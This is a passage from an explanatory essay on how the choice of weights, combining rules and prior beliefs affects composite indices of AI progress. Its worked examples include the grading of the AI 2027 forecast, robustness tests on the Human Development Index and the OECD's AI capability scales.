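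The geometric mean avoids this because it multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, which gives √(3 × ⅓) = 1 even if both ratios are inverted.

| Rule for combining the two scorers | Weight of autonomy relative to power | First event |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of autonomy ÷ power | 1.67 | A |
| Arithmetic mean of power ÷ autonomy | 0.6 | C |
| Geometric mean | 1 | C |

Averaging each domain's share of the total weight also gives equal weights here, but the two rules can differ when one person holds an extreme view. If two scorers give a ratio of 1 and a third gives 27, the geometric mean is 3, while averaging the shares gives a ratio of about 1.9. The median is 1, so the third scorer has no effect under that rule. An organiser should choose the rule before seeing the answers, because the rules differ in how much influence they give to people with extreme views.

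None of these rules can resolve disagreement within a panel. The geometric mean ranks event C first, though neither scorer does. This could be a fair compromise, since both rank C second, but readers who see only the combined result might think both scorers considered the domains equally important. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages of weights tend towards equality and don't describe individuals. Publishing each person's weights would let readers distinguish a panel that agrees on equal weights from one that is evenly split.

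A group can also work with a range of weights instead of an average. Pöyhönen tested this approach with groups choosing between traffic plans and found that it could help structure their discussion. The two scorers on the score sheet would start with a range from ⅓ to 3, where A, B or C could come first. If they agreed after discussion that autonomy deserved at least 1.5 times the weight of power, A would come first across the whole remaining range, and they would not need to settle on an exact number.

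## How weights can carry the scorer's prior beliefs

People who choose weights for a tracker usually already have opinions about where AI is heading. A scorer's prior belief is what they thought likely before seeing the events they score. If that belief influences the weights, the total can seem to confirm it, even when the scorer has recorded every event honestly.

### Two years of events under three sets of weights

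Suppose a tracker's score sheet lists one event like A (the unsupervised software agent) and two like B (the cheaper industrial process) in the first year, then two like A and one like B in the second. The scorer adds up the points for each year.

| Weights | Year one (A, B, B) | Year two (A, A, B) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy × 3 | 26 + 11 + 11 = 48 | 26 + 26 + 11 = 63 | +31% |
| Equal | 10 + 9 + 9 = 28 | 10 + 10 + 9 = 29 | +4% |
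| Power × 3 | 14 + 25 + 25 = 64 | 14 + 14 + 25 = 53 | −17% |

Each yearly total represents the progress made in that year, so a rising total means progress is speeding up. A scorer who expects independent agents to drive rapid progress may well triple the weight on autonomy, and their index then shows a 31% acceleration. Another who expects AI to matter mainly through discoveries that people direct may triple the weight on power and find a slowdown in the same six events.

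The years differ only in that an event like A has replaced one like B, so the yearly total changes by A's total minus B's. If a point of autonomy counts w times as much as a point of power, the change is (8w + 2) − (w + 8) = 7w − 6, which is positive whenever w is above about 0.86. Whether progress "sped up" therefore depends only on whether the scorer ranks A above B.

### Conditional and circular uses

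The first scorer can legitimately say that if autonomy deserves three times the weight of power, progress was 31% faster in the second year. A reader who disagrees with that weighting can ignore the figure. The argument becomes circular if the scorer then cites the 31% as evidence that agents are driving AI progress, because they assumed this when they chose the weights.

The index still contains some information, since it could have fallen. If the second year had brought three events like B, the total with triple weight on autonomy would have dropped from 48 to 33. The rise to 63 shows that events like A became more common, but a count of events shows that too. Only a separately measured outcome could show that the multiplier should have been 1 instead of 3.

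Circular reasoning is harder to notice when it involves several people. A scorer who expects rapid progress picks the weights, a journalist reports the rising index as a sign of rapid progress, and the scorer reads the article and becomes more confident.

### Evidential weight

Some trackers aim to show which of two hypotheses about AI is right, and probability theory supplies a weight for that purpose. Call it "fast" if AI systems will do most AI research within three years, and "slow" if they won't. Suppose a scorer thinks an event like A has a 60% chance of happening this year if fast is true and a 20% chance if slow is true. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the event is under one hypothesis than under its rival, here 60 ÷ 20 = 3. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

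odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(odds afterwards) = log(odds beforehand) + log(likelihood ratio)

The last term is the event's evidential weight. A tracker can add these weights across separate events. With base-2 logarithms, each unit of weight doubles the odds. The probabilities below are invented.

| Observation | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Likelihood ratio | Evidential weight |
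|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event like A | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.58 |
| An event like B | 40% | 32% | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| An event like D | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| No event like A all year | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | −1 |

On these figures, event A counts about five times as much as event B as evidence for fast progress. Event D, the slightly better chatbot, counts for nothing because the scorer expected one either way. A huge event would also count for nothing if it were equally likely under both hypotheses, so evidential weight doesn't measure how much an event changes the world. The last row shows a problem for any tracker that only gives points for things that happen. A year without an event like A should halve the odds of fast progress, but such a tracker wouldn't record it.

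The scorer's prior belief appears only in the odds assigned before the event. A sceptic who gives the fast hypothesis a 20% chance and an enthusiast who gives it 60% can both accept a likelihood ratio of 3 for event A, and so give it the same weight. After the event, the sceptic should move to 43% and the enthusiast to 82%.

They do need to share a causal model, meaning a view of how one thing would lead to another. Someone who thinks AI research is limited by ideas rather than labour might swap the probabilities for A and B in the table. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence (broadly, AI that can do people's jobs) before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can also expect it later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and Epoch AI identifies this as a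 crucial difference between the forecaster Eli Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company. Two people who disagree about this could predict identical benchmark scores and weight them very differently.

The scorer's beliefs can also affect the likelihood ratio when a hypothesis covers several possible futures. Fast progress might come through independent agents or through discoveries that people direct. Suppose an event like A has an 80% chance if progress comes through agents and a 20% chance if people direct it. If the scorer thinks agents are the route in two-thirds of fast futures, the chance of A under the fast hypothesis is ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%, as in the table. If the scorer thinks the share is one-third, the chance is 40% and the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2. The weight therefore depends on how the scorer thinks fast progress would happen, even if it doesn't depend on how probable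 they think fast progress is.

### Counting an event twice

A scorer who gives the fast hypothesis a 20% chance has prior odds of 1 to 4. An event with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes the odds 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%. If the scorer mistakenly counts the event again, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. They then think the hypothesis is more than twice as likely as its rival, when they should think it slightly less likely than its rival.

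Weights make it easy to count the same event twice. Suppose event A convinces a scorer that autonomy matters more than they had thought, so they raise autonomy's weight from 1 to 3. When they recalculate the year's scores, event A's total rises from 10 to 26. If they treat both the new weight and the higher total as reasons to expect fast progress, they have counted event A twice.

Treating related events as independent causes the same error. A log might list an agent's release, its record score on a benchmark and a company's decision to adopt it. If the scorer gives each entry a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds of a fast world rise from 1:4 to 27:4, or a probability of 87%. But once the agent exists, a record score may be almost as likely in a slow world as in a fast one. The ratio for the second event should compare its probability in each world given that the first has happened. If these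 probabilities are 90% in a fast world and 75% in a slow one, the ratio is 1.2, and the first two entries together raise the probability of a fast world to 47%, not 69%.

Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast may be a real case of double counting. He cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding because of the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of new results from three models, including Opus 4.6. Both changes brought his forecast forward. If Opus 4.6 impressed him because it could do long tasks, he counted that ability twice. But if he found it more useful in practice than he expected from a model with its horizon, that was separate evidence, and it was reasonable to use both.

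### Choosing and scoring the events

A scorer's beliefs can affect an index even if the weights are sound. Someone who thinks agents matter most will follow news about agents more closely. Suppose the second year of the example had two events like B, but the scorer missed one because it appeared in a chemistry journal. Counting it, the total with triple weight on power would rise from 64 in the first year to 78 in the second, a gain of 22% instead of a loss of 17%. Leaving out a domain has a similar effect.

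The scorer's prior beliefs can also bias the scores, and a multiplier enlarges any such bias in the domain the scorer cares about most. If the scorer gave the second year's two agents 9s for autonomy instead of 8s, the acceleration under triple weight would rise from 31% to 44%.

Psychologists have shown that people judge evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. The same method supported deterrence for some students and undermined it for others. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both reported stronger views after reading the mixed evidence, though self-reports are weaker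 evidence of a real change in belief.

Forecasters who grade themselves face the same temptation, especially in borderline cases. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded its own ten predictions from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if only full hits count, 45% if partial hits earn half a point and 70% if they earn a full one. The report gives a reason for every verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

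Scorers sometimes make mistakes that count against them. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster describes having predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. Amid a rush of news about AI proving theorems, they decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when they checked properly, the result was more ambiguous.

### Changing the method after seeing the results

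Scorers have the most freedom if they can change the weights after seeing the totals. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments with no real effect to find, so the usual statistical test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time. The simulated experimenter could make four common choices after looking at the data: which of two outcomes to report, whether to collect more data, whether to adjust for sex and which experimental conditions to include. Combined, these choices raised the false alarm rate to 61%. A scorer who tries several multipliers and publishes the most striking result has much the same freedom.

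Analysts can get very different results from the same data without favouring any of them. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to send off players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for players with lighter skin, and 20 teams found a statistically significant effect. The analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences. So if an index matches its maker's expectations, that alone doesn't show that those expectations shaped it.

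### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI companies fully automate coding early in 2027 and build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

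The group gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, with 1 meaning exactly on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, the computing power used for AI, so treating them all equally would have given compute 47% of the weight. The group instead combined the results within each category and then combined the categories. This put overall progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the group used means or medians.

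Weighting individual predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project converted its 65% figure into dates by stretching the scenario's timetable. The table applies the same method to the other figures, starting from April 2025.

| Way of combining the predictions | Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
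| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of method moves the projected arrival of superintelligence by up to 17 months. Unlike these dates, the group's own forecast adjusts for the slower growth it expected in compute and research staff. It places the period from automated coding to superintelligence at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

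The AI Futures Project said it gave compute less weight because most of its uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of compute will make AI, and it can track capability directly. In terms of likelihood ratios, compute might grow at about the same rate whether or not AI was about to automate research, so its growth would be weak evidence either way. The seven compute predictions probably also rise and fall together, so giving each one full weight would be like treating related events as independent. Both reasons are respectable, and neither requires a view about how soon superintelligence will arrive.

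The choice lowered the scenario's grade, so it is hard to accuse the group of flattering itself. The lower grade was also closer to what its members believed by February, when they no longer expected the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The direction of the choice therefore doesn't establish whether their beliefs influenced it.

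Some choices within the categories mattered as much as the weights. The group compared METR's coding time horizons with two versions of its own prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the group's 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on its originally published graph, which contained an error. A grader could therefore use the same measurements to report progress as slightly faster than predicted or about a third slower.

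The scenario's financial predictions also had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach that valuation in June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the best model had gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points by mid-2025.

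AI's effect on the speed of software research, which forecasters call uplift, was well behind the predicted pace. Much of the shortfall came from a revised estimate of the starting point. Suppose forecasters thought AI was making research 1.3 times as fast and predicted a rise to 1.5. They later decide the true figure was 1.1 at the start and is 1.3 now. Uplift has grown by the predicted 0.2, but it shows no growth when measured from their original estimate. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its grade for uplift was "arguably" too harsh for this reason. It also said it had counted progress only through the end of 2025, so Opus 4.6 didn't affect the result.

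The 65% also excludes the scenario's qualitative predictions, which are more open to interpretation. The group judged most of these to be on pace. It counted the prediction about biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to stricter risk levels. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that both companies had acted as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for its stricter level. Another reader, responding to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, pointed out that benchmarks and revenue are graded rigorously but claims about whether AI systems are aligned with human aims are not, because nobody can measure alignment well. A domain can therefore lose its weight because it is hard to measure, even if the scorer cares about it a lot.

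Outsiders who graded the scenario earlier reached conclusions that sound quite different. A July 2025 review was titled *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*. A later one, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, late "by weeks, not months". New results between the reviews could explain part of the difference. But the second reviewer also used an updated version of one benchmark, considering it interchangeable with the original.

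### Later gradings of the same scenario

The group repeated the exercise in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them. Kokotajlo used 75%. Since February, the group had dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark results, where progress had been slow, and those for late-2025 compute, where it had mostly been on pace. It had also begun estimating uplift separately for public models and for those that companies use internally. Lifland and colleagues call these changes minor, and there are good reasons to stop grading deadlines that have passed, but the changes may account for part of the rise from 65% to 75%.

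The forecasters' largest error was in public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right about the survey, but their doubt is also an example of how disappointing results get more scrutiny than welcome ones, because a forecaster whose prediction came true has less reason to question the survey.

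The August update kept the existing method of predicting when AI will automate coding, which uses time horizons, and added two more, which use uplift and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they would imply. But he chose all the inputs himself, so the three answers are less independent than three separate measurements would be. He also moved his forecast a month earlier to reflect the grading of *AI 2027*. That grading, done in February, had also used time horizons, uplift and revenue, so its agreement with the three methods adds little evidence.

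Lifland and colleagues say they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland saw the output of a simplified uplift model before setting his own values. Each of the three forecasters also chose their own weights for the three methods and then adjusted the answer by judgement. Their median dates for automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These dates span more than two years, even though the three work together and share most of their evidence.

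In November the *AI 2027* scenario began to look too slow by one measure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. This comparison gives all the weight to one quantity at one company. In August the group had graded uplift, a related quantity, far below most of its other measures.

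The November update also shows evidence overturning a belief. Under even the group's most aggressive August forecast, an acceleration of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. If the chance had been 20% under a rival model, the likelihood ratio would favour that model by more than 5 to 1. Lifland and colleagues accepted that their model had gone wrong and looked for the cause. They now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

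How much others should change their views depends on what evidence they had already counted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that people should have made a large part of this change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing internally. People who believed the companies would be counting related evidence twice if they treated METR's report as entirely new, while those who had dismissed the claims as marketing had more to learn from it. thezvi also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

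### Stated and unstated weights

The best defense of explicit weights is that every measure of progress depends on a theory of what matters. Someone who publishes a plain list of events has decided what to include, and calling 2026 "the year of agents" weights autonomy above power without giving a number. Unlike IMD with its AI Safety Clock, a scorer who publishes "autonomy × 3" with the domain scores at least tells readers which belief to challenge. Readers can then check that the acceleration disappears if the multiplier is below 0.86.

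The February grading of *AI 2027* supports this reply. The AI Futures Project disclosed that seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, explained why it reduced their weight, and gave the results of the method it rejected. A critic who thinks compute is central to AI progress can base their argument on that method's 75% instead of the 65%.

Even when a scorer publishes the weights, readers can't see which events the scorer missed or, unless the weights were fixed in advance, how many other weightings the scorer tried first. People are also more likely to repeat the 65% than the footnote that explains it, so the name of the index matters. If the scorer in the two-year example called theirs an index of "AI progress", readers could easily overlook the triple weight on autonomy. Few readers would mistake a 31% rise for evidence that AI as a whole was speeding up if the index were called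 "progress towards independent AI".

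## Testing a conclusion under other weights, or reporting no total

A scorer who can't prove that a set of weights is right can still test which conclusions depend on those weights. Some comparisons hold under every set of positive weights, while others reverse after a small change. A scorer can also publish the score for each domain and leave out the total.

### Dominance

The strongest check is for dominance, which requires no weights. One event dominates another if it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. On the score sheet, A dominates D because both score 2 for power, but A scores 8 for autonomy and D scores 1. A therefore ranks above D under any positive weight on autonomy, whatever the weight on power. B and C also dominate D, so D comes last under any positive weights.

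Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that one event ranks above another under every set of weights only if it dominates the other, meaning that it scores at least as high in every domain. Their proof considers the extreme case in which one domain has all the weight. If that domain is autonomy, the event with the higher autonomy score ranks higher, and the same is true for every other domain. An event that scores lower than another in any domain therefore ranks below it under some set of weights.

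Dominance also holds under any change to the scales that keeps the order of scores within each domain, so even someone who thinks autonomy and power can't be measured on a common scale can use it. It holds for geometric means as well as sums. Under the minimum rule, D ties with B but never beats it.

The drawback of dominance is that it leaves many pairs of events unranked. On the score sheet, it ranks only the three of six pairs that include D. Dominance becomes rarer as the number of domains grows. If scores in different domains were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one of two events dominated the other would be 1 in 2 with two domains, but only 1 in 256 with nine. Dominance is more common when scores rise together, as they often do between generations of models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.

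### Break points

When neither event dominates, a scorer can calculate the weight at which their order reverses. Suppose power has a multiplier of 1 and autonomy a multiplier of w. The totals are 8w + 2 for A, w + 8 for B and 5w + 6 for C. B and C tie when w is 0.5, A and B tie at about 0.86, and A and C tie at about 1.33.

| Autonomy's multiplier | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | B | C | A |
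| 0.5 to 0.86 | C | B | A |
| 0.86 to 1.33 | C | A | B |
| Above 1.33 | A | C | B |

Any multiplier above 1.33 on autonomy's weight gives the same order, with A first, so someone who triples that weight doesn't have to defend the number 3. Equal weights leave less room for error, because C loses its lead if autonomy deserves just over a third more weight than power.

Foster and colleagues turn this room for error into a measure from 0 to 1. They mix the scorer's original weights with some other set and ask how large the other set's share can be before any choice of it could reverse the order. For a weighted sum, the answer is:

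robustness = lead ÷ (lead + rival's largest possible lead)

With half the weight on each domain, C scores 5.5 and A scores 5, so C leads by 0.5. A's largest possible lead over C is 3, when autonomy has all the weight. The robustness of C's lead is therefore 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3), or 0.14. C is sure to stay ahead of A only if the original weights make up at least 86% of the mixture. Robustness is 0.33 for C's lead over B, 0.08 for A's lead over B, and 1, the maximum, for every lead over D.

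### Sampled weights

With ten domains, there are too many combinations of weights to summarize in a short list of break points. A scorer can instead draw thousands of sets of weights at random and count how often each event comes first. The score sheet has only two domains, so the exact proportions are easy to work out, and they depend heavily on how the weights are drawn.

| Method of drawing the weights | A first | B first | C first |
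|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy's share of the total weight, evenly from 0 to 1 | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Autonomy's multiplier, evenly from ⅓ to 3 | 63% | 6% | 31% |
| Autonomy's multiplier from ⅓ to 3, evenly on a logarithmic scale | 37% | 18% | 45% |

The second and third methods cover the same range but give different winners. Drawing the multiplier evenly between ⅓ and 3 makes autonomy count for more than power three-quarters of the time, because the numbers from 1 to 3 fill three-quarters of that range. On a logarithmic scale, multipliers from ⅓ to 1 come up as often as those from 1 to 3, so neither domain has an advantage.

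The choice of how to draw the weights is therefore an assumption about them, just as a single multiplier is. The 43% in the first row doesn't mean that A has a 43% chance of being the most important event. Sampling the weights also doesn't test the rule that combines the scores. If the scorer used weighted geometric means with the first method, C would lead in 55% of draws instead of 24%.

### Evidence from rankings of countries and universities

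The best evidence on how much weights matter in practice comes from older indices. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives technical guidelines for building such indices. Researchers have most often tested the Human Development Index, which added up its components before 2010.

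Some early studies reweighted the index and calculated the correlation between the old and new rankings. The correlation can be high even when the ranking changes in the way that matters most to a reader. For example, tripling the weight of autonomy on the score sheet gives a ranking that correlates at 0.8 with the equal-weight ranking, but a different event comes first. Foster and colleagues instead tested individual comparisons between countries. They found that a significant proportion held under all possible weights, but many of those among the top ten countries had limited robustness.

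Comparisons over time can be fragile too. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, examined improvements in countries' index values between 1980 and 2013. More than two-thirds of these improvements failed to hold under at least some of the alternative weights they selected. That share depends on the range of weights tested, and a wider range could only have raised it. Trackers of AI progress also compare periods, and a rise in a tracker's yearly total holds under any reweighting only if no domain's total fell.

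How often a ranking holds under other weights depends on how closely the index's components agree. In *Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth studied the Human Development Index and indices of economic freedom and environmental performance. They link robustness to Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of countries that two components put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With two components and no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the components agree on 80% of pairs, and those comparisons hold under any weights. But a component that nearly always agrees with another adds little to the ranking, so an index can be robust to its weights partly because its components measure much the same thing.

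Another test is whether each component influences the index as much as its weight implies. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures a component's influence by how much the index's variance would fall, on average, if that component were held fixed. Unlike an effective weight, this measure can't be negative. Power's effective weight on the score sheet was −3% when autonomy counted three times, but by this measure its influence would be just under 1%, assuming a straight-line relationship.

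In one invented example, a university dean builds an index that gives equal weight to research, teaching and administration. All three vary equally, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with research. As a result, teaching and administration each have about three times as much influence on the index as research. To equalise their influence, the dean would have to give research 46% of the weight and the other two 27% each, which would look like favouritism towards research.

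Paruolo and colleagues then examined six real indices, including two versions of the Human Development Index and two university rankings. The stated weights hardly ever matched the components' influence. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance that the developers claimed. This can happen when components are closely correlated. If two components have a correlation of 0.9, an index based entirely on the first will still have a correlation of 0.9 with the second. No set of non-negative weights could make the first count twice as much as the second on this measure, so a developer who wanted that would have to change the components or how the index combines them.

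### One audit on three capability scales

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far the language models tested in 18,574 papers were behind the best ones available at the time. It first uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then replaces the ECI with each of two other scales and repeats the analysis. Arena Elo rates models by people's choices between pairs of answers, and the Artificial Analysis index combines benchmarks.

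| Result | ECI | Arena Elo | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance behind the best available model | 10.45 | 94.43 | Above zero |
| Growth in that distance per year | 4.07 | 28.8 | Above zero |
| Median distance behind a better model from the same family | 12.63 | 111.89 | 0 |
| Papers that failed all three of the audit's checks | 8.9% | 7.9% | 10.8% |

The first two results have the same sign on every scale. The third, which compares a tested model with a stronger one that the same company released within 90 days, holds on Arena Elo but disappears on Artificial Analysis. On the ECI the gap could not have been zero, because Gringras and Salahshoor included a paper only if the ECI rated the other model higher. They don't know why the scores tie on Artificial Analysis. The scale may be too coarse to separate some models, or both models may have been matched to the same entry.

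These comparisons are useful, but changing the scale also changes the sample, because Arena Elo covers 64% of the papers and Artificial Analysis 55%. The ECI and Arena Elo also have a correlation of 0.93 across the 53 models they share, so agreement between them supports a conclusion less than agreement between two unrelated measures would.

Other choices also affected the results. Of the 4,014 papers behind the third result, 2,588 compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose dates in the data are 90 days apart. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 makes the difference 91 days, just over the 90-day limit. Using that date cuts the median from 12.63 to 8.54.

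The share of papers failing all three checks depended much more on a definition than on the scale. A paper failed the check on how it presented its conclusions only if it both generalised about "AI" and lacked a comparison with people. When either fault was enough, the share failing all three rose from 8.9% to 36.8%. A tracker that tests ten sets of weights but only one set of definitions could miss its largest source of uncertainty.

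### Fixing the weights in advance

These checks show how much a result depends on the weights, but they don't stop a scorer from choosing weights to suit the result. A scorer can prevent that by publishing the weights before the events occur. The plan should also cover the list of domains, the rules for awarding points, the kinds of event that count and the formula for the total. Otherwise the scorer could keep the multiplier at 3 and still get the desired result by scoring autonomy generously.

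Reynolds uses the invented law firm to show why the timing matters. Before seeing the results, the firm decides to approve its AI research assistant for a type of request only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos have serious defects. In one test, two of 200 memos have such defects. That is 1%, but the upper limit of the estimate is 3.11%, so the firm must call the result unresolved. If it could choose the threshold afterwards, 3.2% would look just as reasonable, and the assistant would pass.

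Reynolds warns that a fixed rule reduces this freedom without removing it, because somebody still has to judge borderline cases. Registering a plan publicly also doesn't guarantee that every check in it will be published. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor registered a plan that included checking the ECI against three other weightings of its benchmarks. One gave each group of benchmarks equal weight, one used only coding and mathematics, and one used only knowledge and writing. They openly say that they didn't report results for any of the three, and readers who see the plan can ask for the missing checks.

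Fixed weights can also become outdated. If agents start doing most AI research on their own, a weight on autonomy from two years earlier may be too low. The scorer can announce new weights for the following year and publish totals under both the old and new weights for a while, so that readers can tell a change in AI from a change in the formula. Announcing the weights early doesn't make them neutral, because a scorer who expects agents to drive progress can still triple the weight on autonomy beforehand.

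### Testing an index on later outcomes

Once the weights are fixed, a scorer can test whether the index helps predict something. Shin tested the index of countries' productive capacity by leaving out one country at a time and predicting its economic output from the pattern in the others. Adding the AI factor to population and human capital reduced the typical error from 0.723 to 0.641, about 11%. But the output figures were for 2024, so the test shows how well the index matches existing differences between countries, not whether it can forecast changes.

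Shin also reports that the results were stable under 27 alternative rules. This is only limited reassurance, because the AI factor ranges from 1 to 2, while the largest countries have thousands of times as many people as the smallest. The factor can at most double a country's score, so changing its rule can't change a ranking of total capacity much.

A tracker's test should use outcomes that nobody knew when the scorer fixed the weights. Suppose one forecaster uses the index and gives a 70% chance that AI companies' revenue will double within a year, while another ignores the index and says 50%. A common way to grade forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If revenue doubles, the forecaster who used the index has an error of 0.09 and the other has an error of 0.25. If it doesn't, the errors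 are 0.49 and 0.25.

One question is therefore weak evidence about the index. Over many similar questions, the forecaster who says 70% will do better if more than 60% of the events happen. The rival forecaster should also see the profile. Otherwise, a better forecast might only show that the domain scores are informative, even if the weights added nothing.

### Publishing only the profile

A scorer who isn't trying to predict one outcome may not need a total. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes AI Capability Indicators that are reported without one. There are nine separate scales, for abilities such as language, vision, creativity and social interaction. Each runs from level 1, which covers problems AI has already solved, to level 5, where AI can match every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment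 experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The first ratings date from November 2024, and the OECD planned to update them in early 2026.

The OECD keeps the scales separate because it expects AI to advance at different rates in different areas. An average of the nine levels would help neither a school system deciding what to teach, which may care about language and creativity, nor a factory owner, who may care more about how well robots handle objects.

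Reynolds's more general argument against totals is that they discard information a later user may need. In one of his invented examples, a model takes a 100-question test twice under different conditions, and its average score doesn't change. The average can't show whether the score on every question stayed the same, or half the scores rose by 20 percentage points and half fell by 20. Averages also hide changes in real data. Across 32 comparisons in a published dataset, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions typically moved by about 6.8 points.

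The score sheet loses information in the same way. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, eleven pairs add up to 10. A reader who knows only event A's total can't tell whether it involved an unsupervised agent with little power or a powerful model that people directed at every step.

A profile can also show a trend without settling the argument about weights. In the two-year example, where one event like A replaced one like B, autonomy points rose from 10 to 17 and power points fell from 18 to 12. Scorers who disagree about whether progress sped up can all accept those figures.

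But a profile still combines some scores. Most of the OECD's scales cover several aspects of an ability, and AI reaches a level only if it reliably manages all of them, which amounts to a minimum rule within each scale. Where tests don't exist, experts use their own judgement. The ratings also describe the best performance of AI as a whole, so there may be no single system that matches all nine ratings. Reynolds adds that even a score for one domain can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

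The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* similarly requires a full score in every domain. Weights would not affect whether a system met either standard, only how close it was judged to be.

### Decisions without a published total

The main objection to publishing only a profile is that anyone who has to act on it must still weigh the domains. If the tracker gives no weights, a regulator who can investigate only one of events A, B and C will use their own, perhaps without noticing or writing them down. This could be worse than using a rough formula, since Dawes found that people are bad at combining measurements in their heads. A journalist might also add up the published scores, which would give every domain equal weight without anyone having argued for it.

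Reynolds accepts that decisions require trade-offs. His law firm could do without the assistant, use it only for search suggestions, or let it draft memos with a thorough or a light review. The firm can use the tests to estimate how many defects each policy would involve and how much of the lawyers' time it would take. The tests don't determine how many hours of work are worth spending to prevent one defect. On this view, the people who measure a system's performance should report it and leave the choice of weights to the people responsible for the decision.

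*Frontier Lag* shows how hard it is to avoid combining scores. Gringras and Salahshoor divide a paper's distance from the best available AI into three parts: the model's age, its tier within its family, and the settings used to test it. They publish the parts separately and leave readers to weight them. But one of their secondary measures averages up to six settings with equal weights, and their headline failure rate counts papers that fail three checks at once. Both measures involve a choice about how to combine results, though neither assigns weights to the three parts.

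Publishing break points alongside the profile would answer much of the objection. The regulator could drop event D immediately, because all three of the others dominate it. To choose between A and C, they would only need to decide whether a point of autonomy is worth more than 1⅓ points of power. Someone who thinks it is worth anywhere from 2 to 10 points can choose A without settling on a number, but someone whose range is 1 to 2 would have to look more closely at the two events or at what the investigation is meant to prevent.
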